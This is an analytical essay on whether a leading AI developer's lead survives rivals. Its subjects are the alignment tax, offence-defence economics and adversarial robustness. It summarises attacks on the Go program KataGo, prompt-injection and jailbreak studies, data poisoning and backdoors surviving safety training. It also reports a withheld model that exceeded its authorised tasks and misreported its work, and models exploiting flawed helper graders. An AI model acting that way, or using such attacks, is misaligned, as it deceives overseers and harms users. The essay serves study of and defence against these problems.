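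Carlsmith's most extreme example is a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, wouldn't do that. Two ordinary rivals in a wasteful race could agree to slow down because both would gain, but a locust enjoys the waste and so has no reason to agree.

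Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition from such values. That much control also frightens him, because it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. A reader of the talk was less worried. The reader thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and so estimated that ignoring the problem would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value.

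Space colonisation is remote from today's competition between developers, but that competition has a milder form of the same problem. A follower willing to steal models or skip safety tests has options that a more scrupulous leader lacks.

### Drexler's case for containment

Christiano adds that a majority that can stop a dangerous minority doesn't need to copy it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that a well-prepared world could stop even superintelligent AI.

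Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects AI to develop as a growing range of services, such as translation and engineering design. Each service does a limited task, and together they can eventually do almost anything. By the time someone builds a superintelligent agent with broad goals of its own, other people could already have used services of comparable ability to build strong defences, with no hostile AI to interfere.

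He also expects the world's total AI capacity to far exceed that of any single system. Developers could have several different systems of similar ability check one another's work in ways that make collusion difficult. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a viewer's notes on one of his talks, adds that powerful actors won't try to take over the world because others might well stop them, with bad results for the aggressor.

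This argument applies best when the misaligned AI belongs to a follower. Drexler acknowledges that if progress sped up steeply and depended on private tools, one leader could pull far ahead of its competitors and concentrate capabilities in its own hands. If that leader's AI were misaligned, others might have nothing strong enough to contain it. His argument also requires people to build the defences in time, and companies with excellent AI services could still use them mostly to make products.

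### The alignment tax in compute

The alignment tax, or the extra resources needed to make an AI aligned, can offset part of a compute advantage. Suppose a leader has ten times the compute of a careless follower, but needs twice as much compute to build an equally capable model. Its effective advantage is then fivefold, and its lead falls from 11 months to about eight by the naive formula for calendar lag.

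| Extra compute the leader needs | Remaining advantage | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 11 months |
| 2 times as much | 5 | 8 months |
| 5 times as much | 2 | 3 months |
| 10 times as much | 1 | none |
| 20 times as much | 0.5 | 3 months behind |

A careless follower would overtake this leader only if the tax were more than tenfold. If the same tax applied to the follower, the ratio between them wouldn't change.

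The margin looks smaller when estimated from the measured lag. Chinese models trail by seven months on the ECI, which corresponds to an effective American advantage of only about fourfold. A twofold tax would reduce the American developers' lead to between three and four months, and a fourfold tax would eliminate it.

### Paying the tax in time

The tax also includes delays and cancellations of models. OpenAI had planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex from October 2026. In late September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and one of how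 it reported what it had done.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model. The company's research may have lost less time than that, since cancelling a release doesn't stop work on the next model. Only part of the delay counts as time lost to avoiding catastrophe, because some of OpenAI's alignment work also improved the product. Customers don't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work.

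Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed training.

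Each time the leader waits 90 days before using a new model, its lead could shrink by three months if a follower doesn't wait too. A leader that started seven months ahead would still be ahead after two such waits, but behind after a third. The lead shrinks less if the leader keeps working with its older model during the wait. If the new model would triple its research speed, the leader makes one month's worth of new-model progress in those three months, so the wait delays it by only two months.

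A law that made all American developers wait would barely change their order, but it could shorten their lead over China. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A developer with a long lead can give up more than a developer with a rival close behind. But the lead makes its AI safer only if the developer uses some of it to proceed more carefully.

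### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued that good AI will stop bad AI, much as the police stop criminals. Amodei is more cautious. He thinks aligned AI is likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

Critics of LeCun's claim reply that the defender's job is harder. An attacker needs to find only one weak target, while the defender has to protect every hospital, bank and power station. The defender also has to obey the law, so a company can't break into other people's computers to repair them, or shut down a rival's data centre because its AI seems dangerous. But the law also gives defenders some advantages. They can work openly with software makers, and governments can arrest attackers and seize their equipment.

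Attacks on software are already cheap. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that an open-weight model could produce exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, for about $1,000 each. But defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, and a single repair can protect every copy of a program.

Even so, outspending the attacker may not be enough. Suppose that widely used software contains 10,000 flaws, and that finding each one costs $1,000. A defender spends $9 million to find 9,000 of them and repairs them all. An attacker spends $1 million to find 1,000 at random, about 100 of which the defender missed. The defender has prevented 90% of the attacks, but one of the remaining 100 may be enough to shut down a power grid.

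### What would cancel a tenfold lead?

The attacker's advantage can be written as a number a, meaning that it takes a units of compute spent on defence to neutralise one unit spent on attack. Let k be the compute ratio and t the leader's alignment tax, and let s be the share of its compute that the leader spends on defence and u the share that the follower spends on attack. The leader can protect itself only if

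(k / t) × (s / u) > a.

With a tenfold lead, no tax and equal shares, an attacker's advantage of 10 cancels the lead. It takes much less if the follower concentrates on attacking:

| Alignment tax | Leader's share for defence | Follower's share for attack | Attacker's advantage that cancels a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| twofold | 10% | 10% | 5 |
| none | 10% | 50% | 2 |
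| twofold | 10% | 50% | 1 |

In the last row, the follower can match the leader's defences even if attacking is no easier than defending. The leader could move more compute to defence, but would then have less for research and customers. If 0.25% of the world's resources were enough to defeat everyone else, the attacker's advantage would be a factor of about 400, and no lead measured so far would come close to offsetting it.

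No single number can describe how hard it is to defend against every kind of attack. A software fix can reach millions of computers within days, while protecting people against a new disease may take months of making and distributing vaccines. The defender's AI may also have flaws that an attacker can exploit.

An advantage for attackers also helps a leader that is willing to sabotage its followers. A leader that obeys the law might refuse to do this, while a misaligned AI in the same position might not hesitate.

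A lead in time helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before attackers can download a comparable model. With open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber skills, a hospital that needs a year to replace its old equipment would still be exposed.

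## Can a weaker AI beat a stronger one by exploiting its flaws?

A leader's AI can be better than its rivals' at almost everything and still fail when an opponent chooses what to show it. Researchers first saw this in image classifiers, programs that label pictures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, traces the discovery to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. To make one, an attacker alters a picture the program labels correctly so slightly that people see no difference, but the program now mislabels it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) points out that language programs have a similar weakness, because adding an irrelevant sentence to a paragraph can ruin their performance.

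Random noise of the same size rarely does this. Suppose a program multiplies 150,000 pixel values by weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, and adds the results. If noise moves each value up or down one level at random, most of the effects cancel out. If an attacker picks the direction for each value, all the effects add up, and the total effect is typically nearly 400 times as large (about √150,000). Real classifiers are more complicated, but small changes can add up in a similar way.

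Defences have helped only partly. FAR.AI reports that DiffPure, one of the best methods available in early 2023, labelled 74% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 43% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Average and worst-case strength

Average-case strength is how well a program does on the inputs it normally gets. Worst-case strength is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst, which are the ones an opponent would choose. Suppose a game-playing program makes 125 moves a game and blunders in one position out of 100,000. Against ordinary opponents, it blunders in about one game in 800. An opponent who knows how to reach one of the bad positions can make it blunder in every game.

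Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how much more often an ideal opponent would beat a player than it would beat a perfect player. Two perfect players who take turns moving first each win half their games, so a program that loses to some opponent 97% of the time has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points. Nobody can calculate exact exploitability for a game as large as Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, so researchers estimate a minimum by training the best attackers they can.

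Strong Go programs seemed likely to have few exploitable weaknesses because they learn by playing against themselves. An idealised form of this self-play provably leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

### The attack on KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a program created by David Wu, plays far better than any person. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, and KataGo needs only about 64 visits to be superhuman.

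Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained a program to beat KataGo by playing against a frozen copy of it. The program learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next move. The attacker could query the network about any position but could not read its parameters.

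The attacker started out playing at random and would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak version. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search more.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing, which let the attacker end the game while it was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Once KataGo had a simple rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

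Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

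Training this attacker took about 14% of KataGo's training compute. An ordinary Go program trained with that much compute would presumably lose to KataGo. The attacker is also weak at Go overall, and even amateurs beat it. So KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Neither a single rating per player nor an ECI score can represent this circle.

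### People copied it

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo program on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several leading Go programs.

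The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not faced in training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, presumably because a person who understands the trick can adapt it to a new opponent.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to protect a Go program and trained new attackers against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

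Wu had already begun using one of them, adversarial training, in which a system trains on attacks against it. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08% at first) started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's May 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions, which had trained on such positions for more than twice as long. They also found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones. KataGo then can't take a stone back, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position.

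For the next defence, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

For the last defence, the researchers trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. With heavy search, the new program played at about the level of top professionals.

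| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | new ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
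| Nine rounds of training | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the study. The May 2024 version lost 56% of games even though Wu had added examples of both earlier attacks to its training three months before.

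The defences made KataGo harder to beat. Some of the new attacks worked only when KataGo did little search. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes an attacker that won 91.5% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. Stopping a known attack also took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. But each defender had learned to beat only the attackers it had trained against. At 16 visits, whichever side had trained last usually won.

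### Why the fixes didn't generalise

Wu explained the problem in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Ring positions differ in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the state of the stones it encloses, and how many empty points each group has left. If ten such features had three possible values each, there would be 59,049 kinds of position, and an attacker would need to find only one that KataGo misjudges. KataGo learns to handle ordinary fights between groups by playing millions of games against itself, but rings seldom appear in those games, and what it learns elsewhere doesn't carry over to them well enough.

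*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives two readings of the original result. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could fix, or there might always be another exploit, however many problems its developers fixed. The defence study fits the second, more worrying reading better. Still, most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring, so a network that had the right concept of a ring might stop nearly all of them at once.

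A better network design may help defend against these attacks. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They started 720 games from positions in which a ring had already formed. The original attacker beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of these games and the mixed one in 24%. The team didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, though, and earlier defences also did well until someone trained a new attacker against them.

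KataGo has kept improving. KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions that training on specific blind spots continued through 2025, and the developers released a very strong new network in April 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that a newer transformer version misreads complicated fights less often. These are improvements in ordinary play, which is a poor guide to how the new networks would do against an attacker trained to beat them.

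Outside Go, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure in environments shared by several AI agents. Retraining the target agents against three fixed attackers protected them, but the protection collapsed when the attackers trained again and their number changed.

### What a rival developer would lack

The Go experiments show that a system with much greater general skill can still lose to an opponent that has studied it. This result may not extend to a follower competing with a leading AI developer, because the attacker in the experiments had advantages that a follower would probably lack.

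One advantage the attacker had was access to KataGo. Anyone can download it, and the attacker could run its network on any number of positions. A leading AI developer can keep its best model for internal use, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. A follower can't choose the inputs of a model that runs experiments inside the leader's laboratory, except perhaps by planting text in papers or web pages that the model reads. A follower can query the models that the leader sells, but only until the leader bans its accounts.

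The attacker could also lose any number of practice games without consequences. Suppose instead that finding a flaw takes 1,000 attempts on the leader's real system, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the leader. The attacker would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing them all unnoticed.

KataGo also stayed the same while the attacker trained. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on one version could fail against a much earlier or later one. After Wu's first fix, they needed additional compute equal to about half the original amount to make their attack work against the new version. If a follower needed two months to build an attack on each new model, and the leader replaced its model every three months, the follower would have a working attack for only one month in three.

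Finally, under the rules of Go, KataGo had to answer every move, couldn't ask a person for help, and lost the whole game through one mistake. A company can have a second system check important decisions, or switch a model off when it behaves strangely. But the rules also restricted Wang and colleagues' program, which could only place a stone or pass, while someone attacking a company's system could forge documents, interfere with sensors or bribe an employee.

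Restricting access may also protect a leader less than it seems to. Pelrine learned the trick from games against KataGo, then used it to beat programs whose networks he could not query. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one. A follower could practise on an open-weight model, or on a model distilled from the leader's. The trained attacker's win rates of 3.5% and 6.1% suggest that most such attacks would fail at first, but a few successes might be enough if the follower could try many times.

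### FAR.AI's case that the flaws will last

FAR.AI argued in March 2023 that highly capable AI systems are likely to remain exploitable. Its researchers knew of no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial job that had withstood an attack by someone with ample resources. Image classifiers were still vulnerable after almost ten years of intensive work. The Go program KataGo was vulnerable despite its superhuman skill at the game, and so were language models, the most general systems of the time.

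Making an AI more robust also seems to make it less capable, which FAR.AI calls a robustness tax by analogy with the alignment tax. DensePure, a leading method in 2022, can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter its label for a picture. It labelled 84% of unaltered test pictures correctly, a level that less robust programs had reached four years earlier. For somewhat larger changes that are still invisible to people, it could guarantee a correct label for only 54.6% of pictures. If advanced AI has a similar trade-off, a developer racing to have the most capable model has a reason to leave it exploitable.

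FAR.AI counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, since an attacker could still trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade. Its researchers subjectively estimated a 20% chance of a solution before transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly), a 45% chance of one afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever finds one. The last two imply an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives before the problem is solved.

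The essay presents a developer's own AI as a greater concern than its rivals. Developers use helper models to score or check the main model during training. If a helper has flaws, training can reward the main model for exploiting them instead of doing what its developers want. A leading developer could therefore lose control of its AI without any attack from a rival, through the same kind of weakness that let a poor Go player beat KataGo.

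### Could capable AI outgrow its flaws?

One reply is that these failures show incompetence. KataGo misjudges rings because it never properly learned when a group of stones is safe, which people can explain to a beginner. An AI that understood the world as well as people do might have no more blind spots than they do. FAR.AI's researchers thought this was plausible but were very unsure. Much of their evidence also comes from systems far less general than today's leading models, and researchers need to measure how robustness changes as models grow.

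Another reply is that Go programs may be unusually fragile, which Wang and colleagues accept as a possibility. A program that practises only against itself never meets an opponent that plays differently. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since the transformer and the convolutional networks shared it. Training against varied opponents might remove the weakness. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should be easy to achieve there. The attacker has few possible moves, the program's only task is to beat opponents, and there is no fundamental trade-off between playing well and being hard to exploit. If researchers can't make a program robust in Go, they have less reason to expect success in messier settings.

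Defenders may also do better when the stakes are higher. If much of the economy relied on AI, governments and companies would spend far more on robustness research than they have so far, and AI could do much of the research. Cryptography is an encouraging precedent. For most of its history people kept breaking each other's ciphers, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, has withstood more than two decades of attempts. However, attackers would also have better AI, and nobody can specify everything a general AI should do with the mathematical precision used to specify a cipher.

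Even if the flaws last, the leader can exploit them in its followers' models too. It can train attackers against those models and has more compute for doing so. Many followers also release open-weight models, so the leader can download one and practise on it unnoticed, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

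## Do such flaws shrink with more compute, and how much could they reduce a lead?

A developer can use extra compute to build larger models, train models against attacks, or let a model reason longer before it answers. If any of these made models hard to exploit, flaws like KataGo's would matter less the further ahead a developer was. Researchers have measured the effects of all three, mostly in language models.

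### Larger models are only sometimes harder to fool

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked two families of models. The Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained most of the models to sort texts into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. Even the smallest models can learn most of these tasks, so mistakes under attack reflect vulnerability to the attack rather than inability to do the task. The attack success rate is the share of a model's correctly labelled texts that it gets wrong after an attacker alters them.

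On film reviews, the attacks' success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. When the task was to judge which of two words was longer, size made no difference. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early account of the project, says that chance differences in training could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

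Larger reward models, which score another model's answers during training, are not reliably harder to fool either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and one kind of attack worked better as model size increased.

Larger models do take more compute to attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the compute an attacker needs to succeed half the time. Going from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion raised that amount 20-fold for a compute-intensive kind of attack, but only 2.8-fold for a kind that uses little compute. Much of the 20-fold increase came from the larger model having 14 times as many parameters, which makes each step of the attack take about 14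 times as much computation. The attacker needed only about 1.4 times as many steps. Given ten steps, the less compute-intensive attack still worked 94% of the time against the larger model.

### Training against attacks works better

Howe and colleagues also used adversarial training, the method that made KataGo harder to beat but left it still vulnerable. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of a model's pretraining compute worked about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack worked less than 10% of the time.

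Larger models needed fewer rounds of this training but more compute in total, because each round used more. They also handled attacks slightly different from the ones they had trained on better than smaller models did, but no model handled very different attacks well.

For any given model, attackers still had the advantage. When the defender doubled its compute for adversarial training, the attacker could restore its success rate by less than doubling its own. If each doubling of defence compute raised the compute needed for an attack by 41%, the defender would need 100 times as much compute to raise it tenfold. But larger models gained more protection from adversarial training that used compute equal to the same share of pretraining compute, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

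In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the spam data under a preregistered plan. The compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% grew as the 0.6 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A Pythia model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute for defence, but ten times as much for pretraining. Defence needed about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model in this analysis and 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

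These figures suggest that a developer with large models can protect them with little extra compute. However, the attacker's strength in the data stayed the same as the models grew, and filtering spam is one simple task. An AI agent that handles email, code and payments can go wrong in many more ways, and a developer may have to train it against all of them.

### Reasoning for longer helps in some cases

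Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether models become harder to fool when they think for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, they attacked the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much compute the models used before answering. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks. In many cases, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

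This worked best when the rules were clear, as when a model had to do a sum and ignore a planted instruction to give a different answer. It worked less well for requests that are harmful in some contexts and innocent in others. For those requests, attackers kept finding wordings that a model could answer without clearly breaking its rules.

Followers can use the same method. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that the method also protects smaller open models, but only while attackers can't see the reasoning. When they can, longer reasoning makes a model easier to attack. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full reasoning, so this favours developers of closed models, such as Anthropic, which shows customers only a summary of it.

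*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust. If so, a developer that has done adversarial training also gains more from each extra minute of reasoning. Unlike training, longer reasoning uses more compute for every answer, so a company that doubles reasoning time can serve about half as many requests with the same chips.

### Newer tests of leading models

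*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. That would favour a leader, since its followers would have to attack with weaker models. When people attack, capability seems to matter much less.

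*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models tended to be more robust, but the correlation was only −0.31 and not statistically significant. The pattern was clearer among Anthropic's models, with rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5.

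*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a similar result for jailbreaks, which get a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. Capability explained only about 10% of the differences between models. This may not be independent evidence, because Davies is also an author of the competition paper, and a correlation of −0.31 also explains about 10% of the differences.

Deliberate work on defence makes a much bigger difference. AISI reports that finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. Davies, who works there, describes an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours and credits engineering effort rather than smarter models. AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

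*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, up to an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Google and xAI have enormous amounts of compute, so compute doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. A rival developer could easily spend more than $14,000 and keep trying for much longer than FAR.AI did.

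A leader can use its compute to make its models more resistant to attack, as OpenAI has done. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections by playing against models that learned to resist them. The training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human testers and could break every earlier model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In test scenarios outside that training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. On other sets of difficult attacks kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, and Wallace and colleagues say the problem is far from solved.

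Anthropic reports even better results for browser agents running Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With so few scenarios, the true failure rate could still plausibly be about 2%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

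The 2026 measurements mostly support Howe and colleagues' conclusion that size or capability alone is a poor defence and that training against attacks helps a lot. They also suggest that a determined developer can achieve more than Howe and colleagues' results indicated, but much of that evidence comes from developers testing their own products.

### What can a rival reach?

A flaw reduces a leader's advantage only if a rival can give the leader's model an input that triggers it and the resulting mistake harms the leader.

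| Leader's activity | What a rival can reach | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Chat products | the model's inputs, through an ordinary account | help that the safeguards should block |
| Agents for customers | emails, websites and code that the agents read | stolen data, spoiled work, lost customers |
| Research agents inside the company | papers, web pages and outside code | leaked secrets, misleading experiments |
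| Training | public text that goes into the training data | hidden behaviour in the finished model |

Public products are the most exposed to attack, but these attacks do little direct harm to research. A jailbreak could help a follower use the leader's model for its own work, as Z.ai tried to do with Fable 5. Attacks on customers' agents could also reduce the revenue that pays for the leader's chips.

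Research agents inside the company matter more to the lead, though a rival can attack them only by planting text for them to read. In the competition, contestants succeeded in 2.5% of attempts against coding agents, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer and 4.8% against agents that use other software tools. These figures probably overstate the risk to a research agent, because the contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to cause.

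An attacker with only a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. The leader's best protection is to notice the attempts. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of alerting the leader, the attacker has only about a one in three chance of succeeding before the leader notices. If the success rate is 8.5% and the chance of alerting the leader is still 1%, the attacker's chance rises to about 89%. Moderate improvements in robustness can therefore protect a leader well if it also watches for attacks.

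A rival mostly can't interfere with a developer's training, except by poisoning the data. AISI said in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested poisoning may be easier than people had believed. Canale cites a study of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in which the larger ones were more susceptible, so this weakness may grow with scale.

Canale also planted a backdoor, or hidden behaviour that a particular signal sets off, in models of five sizes. If the trainer knew the signal, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor, but otherwise it survived safety training at four of the five sizes. A leader that discovered something similar after a three-month training run might have to repeat the run. That could shorten a seven-month lead by up to three months, or less if the leader's other research continued. But a rival would find it hard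 to aim such an attack at one company, since other developers collect much of the same public text.

### How much compute could attacks tie up?

Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute and spends a share s of it on attacks. Suppose also that the leader needs d units of compute to defend against each unit of attack. Defence then ties up this share of the leader's compute:

s × d / k

With k = 10 and s = 0.5, defence uses 25% of the leader's compute if d is 5 and all of it if d is 20.

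The follower also pays for the attacks, since it can't use the same compute for research. The leader has 1 − sd/k left for other work, and the follower has (1 − s)/k. The compute ratio between them becomes

(k − sd) / (1 − s)

This equals the original k exactly when d = k, whatever share of its compute the follower spends on attacks. With a tenfold compute gap, attacks therefore narrow the gap only if defending takes more than ten times as much compute as attacking. The table shows what happens when the follower spends half its compute on attacks. Its lead figures come from the naive formula for calendar lag, which assumes both sides continue in this way.

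| Units of defence per unit of attack (d) | Leader's compute tied up | Remaining compute ratio | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 15 | 13 months |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 11 months |
| 15 | 75% | 5 | 8 months |
| 19 | 95% | 1 | none |
| 20 | 100% | 0 | leader makes no progress |

At d = 5, the leader loses a quarter of its compute but pulls further ahead, because the follower has given up half of its own. Such attacks could still make sense for a follower that wanted to slow the leader down no matter how much compute it gave up, or for one whose allies did the research while it attacked.

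The model assumes that each extra unit of attack requires the same extra defence, which often isn't true. Defensive work done once can protect every copy of an AI model, while an attacker may have to use compute again for each success. For example, with round figures from the range that Howe and colleagues plotted, adversarial training uses a thousandth of pretraining compute, and an attack that uses a ten-millionth then works 2% of the time. One success takes about 50 attempts, so the defender has used 200 times as much compute as an attacker who needs only one success. An attacker who needs 200 successes has to use as much as the defender.

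With d = 200, the formula gives an absurd answer. If k = 10 and s = 0.5, defence would take ten times the leader's total compute, although the training in question uses only a thousandth as much compute as one pretraining run. A constant d makes more sense for a long contest in which the follower keeps inventing new attacks and the leader has to find and train against each one.

The formula also assumes that the leader must answer every attack. The leader could instead accept some losses, add human checks, or withdraw a vulnerable product. Criminals attack the same products, so the leader needs much of this defence even if no rival developer attacks it. But several followers can attack at once. If five followers each had a tenth of the leader's compute and used 10% of it for attacks, the leader would need 25% of its own compute for defence at d = 5.

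Flaws can also cause losses other than compute. An attack that takes few resources could do far more harm than the formula implies if it leaks a secret training method or ruins an important experiment.

### When flaws narrow a lead and when they widen it

Flaws are most likely to narrow a lead when the leader depends on exposed agents for its research and new attacks take far fewer resources than the defences against them. Attacks can narrow a lead more easily when the compute gap is smaller. If the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute, attacks narrow the gap when d is greater than 4. A leader that neglects its defences is also vulnerable, however large its compute advantage.

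The lead should change little if rivals can fool only the leader's public products. The leader might lose customers, but its next model would arrive at about the same time. It can protect its research agents by keeping them away from untrusted text or having people check what they do, but agents that can't read new papers or use outside code are less useful.

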